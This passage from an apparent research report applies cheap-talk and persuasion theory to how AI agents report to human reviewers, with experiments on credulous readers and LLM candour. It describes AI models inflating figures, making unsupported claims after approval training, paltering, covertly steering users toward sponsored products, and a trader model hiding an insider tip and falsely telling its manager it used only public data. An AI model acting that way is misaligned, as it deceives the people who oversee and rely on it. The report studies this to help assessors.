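Suppose that with probability 0.135 the system is held to a policy of reporting "small" whatever the fault, and that otherwise it chooses freely between "small" and "large". This possible commitment lowers both the manager's loss and the system's, even though a report that never varies carries no information. Blume and colleagues give the equilibrium in their work on noisy messages. The manager allots 0.3 of a day after "small" and 0.567 after "large", and the unbound system reports "small" only when the fault needs less than 0.133 of a day. Her loss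 falls to 0.070, the lowest that noise can achieve at this bias, and the system's falls from 0.173 to 0.160.

The useless policy works like the noise described earlier. Without it, the system would never say "small", because the manager would then allot less than 0.3 of a day, the system's target for even the most trivial fault. With it, more than half of the "small" reports come from faults of every size, so she allots 0.3, which lets the system use the word honestly.

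Min (2021), whose findings Lipnowski and colleagues summarise, applied the work on noisy messages to partial commitment. He showed that in Crawford and Sobel's standard case, some chance of commitment leaves both the sender and the receiver strictly better off than no chance of it. He also found that the sender's payoff never falls as commitment becomes more likely.

This is consistent with the central-bank result, because the two senders want different things from the reader's information. The system's average loss is still the manager's plus a constant, so she gains whatever it gains from being bound more firmly. The leader's payoff depends only on how much the firm invests, and she uses extra credibility to hide more bad economies in vague reports. So before asking how firm a commitment is, an assessor should work out what the AI or its developer would do with a firm one. If they would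 disclose everything, as the monitoring system would, more credibility should help the reader.

### A long record in place of a guarantee

Some credibility may come from repetition. A reviewer who reads hundreds of reports can't check each one, but she can count how often the agent says "safe". *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) studies a sender who reports repeatedly and never sees what the receiver does, so the receiver can't reward or punish it in the usual way. The receiver divides time into long blocks and limits how many times each message can count in a block. Once a message reaches its limit, he treats any further use of it in that block as a different message that is still under its limit.

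The quota stops the sender from saying "safe" about everything. Jain proves that a sender who cares only about the decision can then get as high a payoff as it would with full commitment. Repetition therefore gives the coding agent commitment power even if no one binds it to a policy. If it uses that power for the policy it prefers, the reviewer gains nothing.

The result depends on the size of the quota. Suppose the reviewer knows that 30 changes in 100 are safe and allows the agent to report "safe" for only that many. The agent gets 30 merges whichever changes it picks, so it loses nothing by picking the safe ones. Truthful reporting is therefore also an equilibrium, in which the reviewer is right every time. The size of the quota also matters in Jain's own illustration, where a think tank wants one of two reforms passed. The think tank gets a payoff of 5/3 if it may recommend its less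 preferred reform a third of the time. If the quota is a half each, there is an equilibrium in which it recommends the good reform every time and gets 3/2.

But a quota controls only how often the agent says "safe". The agent is indifferent between filling it honestly and filling it at random. If it chose at random and the reviewer kept following its reports, she would merge 9 safe changes and 21 unsafe ones, and would be right 58 times in 100. A small reward for accuracy would make the agent report honestly, but a small preference for getting the changes it favours merged would lead it to call those safe instead. The quota must also match the true share of safe changes, which shifts as the agent's coding improves or the tasks get harder.

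Checks that go beyond quotas can help the reader further. In one of Jain's examples, the state tends to persist, and the receiver requires every second message to repeat the one before it. If it doesn't, he ignores the sender from then on. He gets 7/3 per period this way, compared with at most 2 in the kind of equilibria that quotas alone support.

Jain also sets out the main weakness. Once a quota is full, the receiver has to act on a message that he didn't get, against his own best judgement. This happens in a tiny share of periods when the blocks are long, but the quota constrains the sender only because the receiver does it. In earlier work by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), which Jain discusses, the receiver must always do what seems best to him, and a sender that cares only about the decision gains nothing from repetition. A reviewer who merges the sixty-first "safe" change because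 it looks fine to her removes the constraint.

### What a mistaken estimate costs

The reader in these models knows the credibility exactly. A firm that believed the central bank to be fully independent, when the true figure was 2/3, would take the leader's three-in-four report at face value. It would make 16 large investments, 10 in good economies and 6 in bad ones, and earn a profit of 1/6 per report. That is half of what it would earn if it knew the true figure and the leader had to reveal everything, and less than the 1/4 it would earn with no report. The leader would do better than in any of the earlier cases, with an average investment of 5/3. She therefore has a reason to exaggerate the bank's independence, even though she gains nothing from real independence above 3/4.

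Suppose the code reviewer believes the agent is fully bound by its policy and merges whatever it reports as "safe". If she is wrong about the commitment, the harm depends on the policy. The table shows how many of 100 decisions she gets right, compared with 70 if she ignores the reports.

| True credibility | Agent's preferred policy | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 62 | 86 |
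| 0.5 | 50 | 65 |
| 0 | 30 | 30 |

Under the agent's preferred policy, merging is barely worthwhile for the reviewer, so any failure of the commitment leaves her worse off than she would be without the agent. Under full disclosure, she is better off with the agent as long as its credibility is above 4/7, even if she has overestimated it. She can also be too cautious. If she ignored a fully disclosing agent with a credibility of 0.8, she would make 16 fewer right decisions in every 100.

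An estimate of an AI's credibility should come from cases where it has something to gain by departing from its policy. Lipnowski and colleagues extend their analysis to credibility that varies with the state of the world, as when an autocrat may interfere with the media more readily in a country rich in resources. Suppose the coding agent, bound to full disclosure, follows the policy for every safe change but for only 40 percent of unsafe ones. If 70 of 100 changes are unsafe, it complies 58 percent of the time, just above the 57 percent threshold. But it reports 42 of the unsafe changes as "safe", along with the 30 safe ones, and a reviewer who merged every change reported as "safe" would make the right decision on 58 of the 100. Its accurate reports on safe changes don't help her judge its credibility, because an agent that ignored the policy would also report those as "safe".

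The reviewer can also measure the relevant figure by planting flaws and counting how many the agent reports as "unsafe", provided the agent cannot tell them from real ones. Precision is a problem near the threshold. With 100 planted flaws, the estimate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so it can't separate a credibility of 0.60 from one of 0.57. Separating them would take about a thousand planted flaws. If the estimate falls that close to the threshold, the reviewer loses little by ignoring the reports, because at the threshold they are worth nothing to her.

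## What human readers do with reports

An accurate estimate of an AI's credibility helps only readers who use it. The guarantee that a known reporting policy can't leave a reader worse off assumes that she applies Bayes' rule. But some people take reports at face value, and others react too little or respond to the wording. For them, commitment can have the opposite effect to the one the theory predicts.

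### A reviewer who believes every report

Suppose a credulous reviewer merges every change unless the agent reports a flaw. She is right 30 times in 100 with an unbound agent, which never reports one, and 70 times in 100 with an agent bound to the policy it would choose for a Bayesian reviewer. These figures, and the others in this part and the next, were calculated for this report from the code-review example and are not experimental results.

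| Right decisions per 100 | Nothing binds the agent | Agent bound to its preferred policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian reviewer, claims not checkable | 70 | 70 |
| Bayesian reviewer, claims checkable | 100 | 70 |
| Credulous reviewer, claims not checkable | 30 | 70 |
| Credulous reviewer, claims checkable | 30 | 70 |

Being able to check an agent's claims doesn't help the credulous reviewer, because an agent that hasn't committed to a reporting policy doesn't mention flaws, and she takes that as good news. Commitment helps her because the agent then reports 40 of the 70 flaws, but it hurts a Bayesian reviewer who can check the agent's claims.

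Being right 70 times in 100 is no better than rejecting everything, and it is much worse if the two kinds of mistake differ in cost. Let a missed safe change cost 1 and an unsafe merge cost 4. The average cost per change is then:

- 0.3 if she ignores the reports and rejects everything, because she misses 30 safe changes in 100
- 1.2 if she believes the committed agent, because she merges 30 unsafe changes
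- 2.8 if she believes the uncommitted agent, because she merges all 70

Commitment protects her from the worst outcome but leaves her four times worse off than she would be with no report. Even the lenient policy, which calls only 10 unsafe changes "safe", leaves her with a loss of 0.4. She benefits from believing the agent only if it makes fewer than 7.5 false "safe" reports per 100 changes.

The strict reviewers described earlier lose as much from each mistake as the credulous reviewer does, but they merge only when a change is at least 80 percent likely to be safe. An agent that had to persuade them would limit itself to 7.5 false "safe" reports, and the credulous reviewer would then lose nothing by believing it. The harm comes from a policy that suits readers with lower standards.

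For the commitment to protect anyone, some readers must also be careful. If the agent knew that every reviewer was credulous, it would commit to saying "safe" every time. Suppose a share g of reviewers is credulous and the rest are Bayesians who merge when they are at least 50 percent sure a change is safe. The agent's usual policy gets 60 merges per 100 changes from both groups, while always saying "safe" gets 100 from the credulous reviewers and none from the others. The agent therefore prefers its usual policy only if g is below 0.6. If the careful reviewers need to be 80 percent sure, the limit falls to 0.375. Without a commitment, the agent says "safe" every time, however few reviewers are credulous, because the careful ones ignore its reports.

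### Readers who react too little or too much

A reader may also update in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Suppose the reviewer moves only halfway from her prior to the probability that Bayes' rule gives. After a "safe" report that is true 50 percent of the time, she puts the probability that the change is safe at 40 percent and rejects it. To get a merge, the agent has to make its "safe" reports true 70 percent of the time, because halfway from 30 percent to 70 percent is 50 percent. It then reports "safe" for the 30 safe changes and about 13 unsafe ones, so she decides correctly on about 87 of every 100 changes, 17 more than a Bayesian would.

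A reviewer who adjusts her belief a quarter more than a report warrants will merge even when a "safe" report is true only 46 percent of the time. Out of 100 changes, the agent then gets 35 unsafe ones merged, and she decides correctly on 65, fewer than if she ignored its reports. A reviewer who adjusts her belief by less than two sevenths of what a report warrants won't merge even when the agent proves that a change is safe.

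The earlier graphical method still works in these cases, with the step at 0.7 or 0.46 instead of 0.5, because each reviewer's mistake is predictable from the correct probability. In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), which Fréchette and colleagues cite, De Clippel and Zhang study how robust the theory is to readers who don't update by Bayes' rule.

### Commitment in the laboratory

Fréchette and colleagues tested how people play a game very close to the code review. A computer draws a ball from an urn that holds one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red, so red corresponds to "safe".

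Before the draw, the sender moves sliders that set how often each colour will produce the message "red", the message "blue" or no message. The receiver sees these settings. As in the model described earlier, the sender may secretly revise them after learning the colour, and credibility is 20, 80 or 100 percent, depending on the treatment. In three of the six treatments, one at each level of credibility, the software blocks false messages, so the sender can only tell the truth or say nothing. The 384 subjects, all New York University undergraduates, each took part in one treatment and kept one role for 25 paid rounds, with random rematching between rounds. Both players saw the full result after every round, and the analysis uses the last ten rounds.

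Informativeness here is the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make from the sender's messages. It is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they settle the colour. In the 80 percent treatments, each sender announced settings before learning the colour and revised them afterwards. When senders could lie, informativeness was 0.43 for the announced settings and 0.02 for the revised ones. When they couldn't lie, it was 0.83 and 0.99. Both differences are in the direction theory predicts.

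The size of the effect was a different matter. The table gives the informativeness of all messages in each treatment.

| Probability that the announced settings apply | Lies possible: predicted | Lies possible: observed | Lies blocked: predicted | Lies blocked: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

At full commitment, blocking lies more than doubled the informativeness of the messages, although the theory predicts no difference. Fréchette and colleagues trace most of this gap to senders they call commitment-blind, who behave as if they had no commitment. When lies were possible, in 30 percent of the strategies at 80 percent commitment, the sender reported "red" for every ball in both stages, so the receiver learned nothing. When lies were blocked, in 33 percent of the strategies, the sender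 disclosed every red ball and stayed silent about the blue ones in both stages, so the receiver learned nearly everything. A statistical model that includes commitment-blind senders reproduces 70 to 80 percent of the gap.

This is a practical argument for checkable claims even when the commitment is firm. But it relies on senders failing to exploit their power, and the experiment can't show why they fail. They may not have understood commitment, may have misjudged the receivers, or may have anchored on what they planned to do later. A coding agent that had learned from thousands of merge decisions might exploit its power more fully.

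### What the receivers did

The receivers paid attention to how binding the announcement was, and mostly disregarded announcements that the sender would probably abandon. When lies were possible and commitment was complete, receivers who saw "red" guessed red 40 percentage points more often if the announced settings made red the more likely color than if they didn't. At 20 percent commitment, the difference was only 6 points.

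Receivers were not Bayesians, however. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Supplement to “Rules and Commitment in Communication”*, examine a simpler version with full commitment and only two messages. Receivers guessed red 57 percent of the time when the evidence favoured red and 11 percent when it favoured blue. A reader who follows the policy would treat all messages that made red more likely than not alike, but receivers guessed red 62 percent of the time when such a message read "red" and only 38 percent when it read "blue".

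Most receivers behaved as if they had a personal cut-off for how much evidence they needed. Only about a quarter had cut-offs within 5 percentage points of a Bayesian's. Some demanded much more evidence and some much less. In the treatment closest to cheap talk, with 20 percent commitment and lies possible, everyone who departed from the Bayesian benchmark was gullible.

A receiver who ignored every message and guessed blue would earn $1.33 a round on average. Fréchette and colleagues report receivers' guesses in rounds where the announced settings were at least 95 percent truthful for both colours. At full commitment, receivers in these rounds guessed right 88 percent of the time, worth $1.76 a round, although they would have been right at least 95 percent of the time if they had believed the messages. Their most common mistake was to guess blue when the ball was red. At 20 percent commitment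 they guessed right 67 percent of the time, the same as if they had ignored the messages and always guessed blue.

Gullibility did these receivers little harm because the senders didn't lie at every opportunity. In the 20 percent treatment, senders who had learned that the ball was blue still admitted it 24 percent of the time and said nothing 12 percent of the time. Receivers guessed red in 26 percent of the near-truthful rounds, and half of those guesses were right. If every sender had always said "red", a receiver who believed them would have been right only a third of the time. An AI that consistently used its best strategy would therefore be more dangerous to gullible readers than these students were.

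The sceptics, by contrast, gave senders a reason to offer more evidence, since readers who underreact need more of it, as in the arithmetic above. Given how the receivers responded, the most profitable policy under full commitment would have scored 0.60 for informativeness when lies were possible, against 0.50 in theory. The supplement adds a treatment in which the receiver earned only 67 cents for a correct red guess, so she needed to be 75 percent sure before choosing red. On a related measure of how far the messages separate the two colours, the senders' score rose from 0.30 to 0.42. The theory predicted a rise from 0.25 to 0.63, so strict readers got more information, but only about a third of the predicted increase.

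### Silence, trust and disclosed interests

Older experiments on cheap talk, several of which Fréchette and colleagues summarise, found that readers trusted too much. Cai and Wang (2006) found that senders told more of the truth than theory predicts, and that receivers still believed them more than they should have. Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz (1999) added cheap talk to a market in which theory predicted no trade. The messages increased trade, partly because buyers were too credulous.

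When senders can't lie, receivers usually make the mistake of not being suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2020) found that receivers did this and that senders took advantage by disclosing less. If the manager who releases changes in proportion to their quality made this mistake and read silence as average quality, the agent could stay silent about the quality of every change rated 0 or 25 and still get it released to half of the users.

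Unravelling has also failed outside the laboratory, with nutrition labels on salad dressing (Mathios, 2000) and restaurant hygiene grades (Jin and Leslie, 2003). Other experiments have found that some senders disclose verifiable evidence in a deliberately confusing form. But the receivers in Fréchette and colleagues' experiment responded to silence much as they responded to the message "red" when the two carried the same evidence. They also saw the sender's settings and learned the true colour after every round. A code reviewer usually doesn't see the sender's settings or learn whether a change she rejected was safe.

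Telling readers what the sender stands to gain can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) is a well-known study of how this happens when human advisers disclose a conflict of interest. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) lists ways earlier studies found disclosure to fail: people give biased advice too much weight, feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust, or recognise the manipulation and don't change what they do.

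### People advised by an AI with something to sell

Commercial interests already influence AI systems. *Just Ask for a Table* (Wu et al., 2026) reports that Google put ads in its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and that OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how a commercial interest can affect a purchase. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 regular eBook readers chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly designated one in five displayed books as "sponsored". One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers then asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's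 detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
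| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels lowered the share by 5.7 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The choice of model made no significant difference either.

A "Sponsored" label shows readers that someone is paying for the recommendation, but not how the payment affects the advice. A reader who knows the adviser's reporting policy knows how often a recommended book would suit her. The chatbot made the same arguments with labels as without. Salvi and colleagues found that it persuaded people mainly by making the alternatives look worse. It added caveats to unsponsored books and described them flatly, and people chose sponsored books more often when it did either. It rarely made things up, so a ban on false statements would have left most of the persuasion in place.

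The experiment provides less evidence about harm. After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction, but with about 400 people in each condition, the test would probably miss a difference of less than 7 percentage points. When participants learned which books were sponsored and chose again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in each persuasion condition and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search condition. All the books came from lists of popular titles, so a poor choice did little harm, but the same influence over loans or medicines could do much more.

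A fuller explanation can work better than a label. Smith and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that secretly pushed them towards a harmful belief, such as favouring high-risk decisions about money. For 238 of them, the screen marked manipulative replies after the third exchange. These participants could open a marked reply to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim. Their beliefs shifted 78 percent less towards the chatbot's aim than those of the other 250.

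The experiment's design limits what a deployer can learn from it in two ways. First, the marks came from the chatbot's own plan, which the software recorded before each reply, so they were only as reliable as the chatbot's report of its intentions. When the researchers tried to label 100 replies from the text alone, two of them agreed with each other only moderately (0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and an automated classifier barely agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). Second, every participant spoke to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the same marks would make people reject good advice, which would also harm readers who underreact.

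### Testing the actual readers

An assessor can find out which kind of readers a deployment has by randomising what they see. She needs a set of changes whose safety she knows, with the same mixture of safe and unsafe changes as in normal work, and three groups of decisions:

1. Reviewers decide without a report.
2. Reviewers decide with the AI's report.
3. Reviewers decide with the report and an explanation of the policy.

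No reviewer should see the same change twice. The score should again weight errors by how serious their real consequences are. The explanation should state the policy as a frequency, such as "of 40 changes this agent reports as safe, 30 are safe". A warning that the agent favors approval is closer to the "Sponsored" label, which had little effect.

The group that receives no report matters most, and evaluations often leave it out. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with such a group. Some of its 572 participants served as the human advisers. The rest decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity after talking to a language model, to one of those advisers or to nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they gave. A survey of how much people liked the advice would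 have suggested a large effect.

People can give higher ratings to an AI that gives worse advice. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) compared an extroverted AI adviser with a conscientious one. The extroverted adviser gave worse advice, but participants trusted it more.

The assessor can also calculate how a Bayesian reader would score under the same policy, which helps show whether a low score comes from the report or from how people read it. Suppose the agent follows the lenient policy, under which a Bayesian is right 90 times in 100 and a reviewer without reports 70 times. If real reviewers score 76 with the report alone and 84 with the explanation as well, the explanation adds more than the report alone did, but readers still miss 6 of the 20 points they could have gained. If they score 76 both times, they aren't using the explanation, and rewording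 it may help less than changing the policy. If they score below 70, the report is harming them, even if a Bayesian would gain from it.

Small tests won't settle whether an AI's reporting policy improves readers' decisions. By the usual standard, detecting a rise from 70% to 80% correct decisions takes about 290 decisions in each group, and detecting a rise to 75% takes about 1,250. More are needed if a few reviewers make most of the decisions, because each person's habits then affect many of the results.

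The assessor can tell from the pattern of errors whether reviewers trust the agent too much or too little. Credulous reviewers merge nearly everything the agent calls "safe", even when the assessor gives them reports from an agent with a less accurate policy and tells them so. Sceptical reviewers reject many safe changes even under full disclosure. The assessor should repeat the test after some weeks of normal use, because laboratory subjects who see every result may learn habits that working reviewers never develop, and trust may grow in a team that rarely finds out which of its merges were bad.

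## How language models report when nothing binds them

Whether a commitment helps or harms readers depends on what the AI would have written without it. So far, this report has used the equilibria of a game as that comparison. But a language model not trained on the game need not play any of its equilibria, so an assessor has to find out how the model actually reports. In a direct test of the monitoring example, language models revealed far more than any equilibrium allows. Models trained on user satisfaction were much less candid.

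### Eight models in the monitoring system's place

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave language models the problem of the monitoring system whose goal is always to get a little more time than a fault needs. Each prompt stated the true value ω to six decimal places, the bias b and the model's own aim in the game, and asked for one short message to the receiver. One version was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one told it that accurate and honest communication was important. The researchers used five values of b and the same 200 values of ω for every combination of model, bias and prompt.

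The study began with four preregistered models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. It then added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Including some further prompts, the study used 39,569 calls.

The score was normalised mutual information, which is 1 if the messages always identify which twentieth of the range ω lies in and 0 if they reveal nothing about it.

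| Bias b | Most informative equilibrium | Models' messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The averages exclude Llama because it broke the required format in 16.4 percent of its replies, above the 10 percent limit the researchers set beforehand. The other models' messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but at b = 0.12 they still scored about 4.5 times as high as the equilibrium.

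Most messages were just a number, the true value ω plus the bias b. At b = 0.12, a fault that needed 0.2 of a day would be reported as 0.32, the amount the system prefers the manager to allot. At b = 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reports were within 0.002 of ω + b. That count covers all three prompts, so even the models told to be honest added the bias. Their reports were false, but anyone who knew the bias could subtract it to get the true value.

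### What the inflated figure costs a reader

A manager who takes the figure at face value allots ω + 0.12 and is wrong by 0.12 every time, so her loss is 0.12² = 0.0144. Her loss is slightly lower if she never allots more than a full day. The table compares her with other managers at the same bias.

| At b = 0.12 | Manager's loss | System's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.083 | 0.098 |
| Best equilibrium without commitment | 0.035 | 0.050 |
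| Inflated figure, taken at face value | 0.0144 | 0 |
| Inflated figure, manager subtracts 0.12 | 0 | 0.0144 |
| System bound to full disclosure | 0 | 0.0144 |

Even the trusting manager loses less than half of what she would lose in the best equilibrium. A commitment to full disclosure therefore reduces her loss by 0.0144, rather than the 0.035 expected from the theory, and it doesn't help a manager who already subtracts the bias. The trusting manager's loss is roughly b², where b is the bias, and once b reaches about 0.3, she would do better with no report.

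Hasani Balyani and colleagues' conclusion that the exaggeration gains the sender nothing holds only if the reader corrects for it. The trusting manager gives the system exactly the allotment that maximizes its payoff, so training a model on the decisions of trusting readers would reward it for continuing to inflate its figures.

A commitment could also leave the manager worse off than these unbound reports do. The earlier system that prefers even schedules has an ideal allotment of 3/8 of a day plus a quarter of what the fault needs. If it could commit to the policy that best serves its stated payoff, it would choose silence, and the manager's loss would be 0.083. If it were unbound and stated its ideal figure, as the tested models did, a manager who knew the formula could work out what the fault needs and lose nothing, and one who took the figure at face value would lose 0.047. The experiment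 used only constant biases, so it is a guess that models with these payoffs would also state their ideal figure.

### Could the models have been vaguer?

The models may have been candid only because they could not work out the equilibrium. To test this, the researchers told them how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. The reasoning models then often stated one of the correct intervals: Gemini 3.5 Flash in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20 to 64 percent. The other four models almost never did.

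The first analysis of these replies was wrong. The scoring program fitted one straight line from the first number in each message to ω. This worked for bare figures, but the hint changed the format. The program read "Interval 7" as 7 and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51, and put both on the same scale. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 had stated the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80 percent of its messages, yet the program found two intervals and a score of 0.170. After the researchers decoded each type of message separately, the program found six intervals and a score of 0.540, close to the equilibrium's 0.529. The formula that counted intervals had also been faulty and could not find more than two in any data.

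No check inside the program could have revealed the decoding error. The researchers confirmed the result without using a fitted model, by searching the raw text for each stated interval and comparing it with the theoretical ones. They now recommend this kind of check for any benchmark that uses a learned decoder to score messages.

A model may be able to state the intervals without having worked them out. In another test, the researchers gave the models a count two higher than the true one, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave the true intervals in 9 to 35 percent of its messages. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2 percent, and may produce a partition for whatever number it is given. The formula for the intervals is also standard and was probably in the models' training data.

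None of the reasoning models used the equilibrium intervals unless given a hint, and using them would have increased the models' losses. The simulated reader learns from past messages what each one implies about ω. With this reader, at b = 0.12, the sender loses 0.0144 by stating ω + b and 0.050 by using the equilibrium intervals. The hint increased the models' losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore warn that their results do not show what these models would do when vague messages would reduce their losses.

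The even-schedule payoffs would make a good follow-up. Under them, with the same kind of reader, the system loses 0.047 if it reveals ω and 0.005 if it says nothing. If a model still stated informative figures under those payoffs, that would be much stronger evidence of candour.

### Senders that learn inside the game

The tested models had not been trained to play this game. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, simulated what such training might do. Their sender and receiver are simple learning programs, not language models. Each keeps a table of how well every choice has worked, usually picks the best one, and experiments less over time. The state takes one of six values between 0 and 1. The researchers ran the pair 1,000 times at each of 101 levels of bias, for up to ten million rounds per run.

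Nearly all the pairs reached an equilibrium or came very close to one, and their messages became less informative as the bias rose. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next one down. Above 0.3, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information. Below 0.1, full disclosure is an equilibrium in this simplified game, but the pairs reached it only when the bias was almost zero. If training inside the game had the same effect on a language model, its baseline would move from the near-complete disclosure seen in the benchmark towards the coarse reports that the theory predicts.

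In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) get a different result when only the sender has to learn. Their receiver always knows the sender's current policy and responds to it perfectly. They prove that a sender with more than a minimal bias then never settles into an equilibrium. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender uses one message for all the highest states and keeps changing its code for states below some cut-off. It starts reporting each of these lower states with the message for a higher one, the receiver infers a lower state from that message, and the cycle repeats. The messages stay close to full disclosure throughout, and both sides do better than in the best equilibrium.

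This depends on the reader keeping up with every change in the code. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that communication would be less informative, and might collapse into babbling, if the reader adapted more slowly than the sender. A manager who sees a few fault reports a week and seldom learns how long the repairs should have taken would probably adapt more slowly.

### Training on approval

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence on language models trained to please their users. The researchers simulated a shop where the assistant has information about the features of three products and the customer can see only their prices. The customer asks for a particular feature. For the cheapest product, the researchers made that feature present, absent or unknown to the assistant, and recorded what the assistant claimed. They compared Llama-3-8b before and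 after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings. The ratings here rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three cases are equally common, the feature has a 33 percent chance of being present. A claim that it is present raises that chance to 73 percent before the training but only to 39 percent afterwards. The trained model's claims are therefore close to babbling, meaning that they carry almost no information, yet more than 80 percent of its responses received the top satisfaction rating.

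The training did not seem to reduce the model's knowledge. Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probabilities of its answers to measure its beliefs. After training, its claims to customers depended much less on those beliefs.

To see how this affects the value of a commitment, suppose a coding agent misreported at the same rates. In this example, "feature absent" represents an unsafe change, and any answer other than a positive claim counts as a report of "unsafe".

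| Right decisions per 100 | Before approval training | After approval training |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer believes every report | 88 | 52 |
| Bayesian reviewer who knows the error rates | 88 | 70 |
| Either reviewer, agent bound to its preferred policy | 70 | 70 |

Before the training, binding the agent to its preferred policy would give either reviewer 18 fewer right decisions. Afterwards, the same commitment would give the trusting reviewer 18 more right decisions and make no difference to the Bayesian. The rates come from small, old models in a shopping task, so they don't predict how any current agent would behave. But one round of training reversed the commitment's effect on the trusting reviewer.

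### Leaving things out

A model can also mislead without making a false statement. Liang and colleagues call this paltering, as when an adviser praises a fund's past returns but leaves out its high risks. Before the training, paltering and unsupported claims did about equal harm to customers' decisions. Afterwards, the harm associated with paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's payoff scale, while the harm from unsupported claims hardly changed. These results are less certain than the false-claim rates because a language model decided which statements counted as paltering. Human raters agreed only slightly on these categories, although the classifying model matched the majority of them in 70 to 90 percent of cases.

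Developers may want a model to leave out information. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training agents to disclose selectively on behalf of a principal, the person whose interests they serve. The trained agents gave away less information without misrepresenting facts more often. The scenarios covered only information the principal was entitled to withhold, but the method does not seem limited to such cases. A test that checked only for false statements would miss an agent's omissions, even if its reader needed the missing facts.

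Agents can also omit facts about their own conduct. *When Agents Collude* (2026) includes a transcript in which a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, acts as a trader, receives an insider tip about a merger and trades on it. In its private reasoning, the model plans to leave the tip out of its report to its manager, and the report cites only public market data. When the manager asks about prior knowledge, the model replies that it relied "solely" on public data. The paper classifies this as concealment by omission, but the word "solely" makes the answer false. One transcript shows that this can happen but not how often, and it is weak evidence about larger models.

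Better evidence would come from experiments that change the payoff for omitting information and hold everything else fixed. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) comes close. Language models chose from a menu of reports about the factors behind an answer, including a truthful report and one that suppressed every factor. Under one rule, the auditing depended on what the model reported, and under the other it did not. When the prompt listed the expected payoff of each report, the models nearly always suppressed the factors under the first rule and told the truth under the second. When the prompt only described the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often than when it listed the payoffs.

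Choosing from a menu differs from writing to a person who will act on the report, but the experiment suggests why the prompts made so little difference in the monitoring benchmark. Those prompts stated the model's aim but not the reward for each message. A model that was candid before may omit a fact if it is told that doing so will be rewarded.

### How stable is the candid baseline?

Disclosure on the benchmark stayed nearly complete when the prompt was reworded, which is the best evidence that it is stable. The benchmark did not test stronger pressures, and the other studies suggest that these would matter. When Liang and colleagues told assistants to serve both a user and an institution with commercial interests, all four kinds of misleading language they measured became more common, and unsupported claims rose by about 26 percent in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking models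 to reason before answering didn't reliably help, and it consistently increased paltering. In the book-buying experiment described earlier, an instruction to persuade more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book.

The effect of commercial pressure also differs by model. *TourMart* (2026), an audit of travel agents built on language models, gave Qwen-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the same default instructions. With a commission in place, Qwen refused or hedged in 55.9 percent of its replies, while Llama's replies had a median length of six words and usually leaked internal identifiers. An assessor can't assume that one model's baseline applies to another, or that a model will report the same way once a deployer adds a commission.

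An unbound model is likely to be candid if it hasn't been trained on its readers' reactions and its instructions don't ask it to sell anything. That describes a model fresh from its developer better than a product tuned on user ratings for a year.

### Measuring one model

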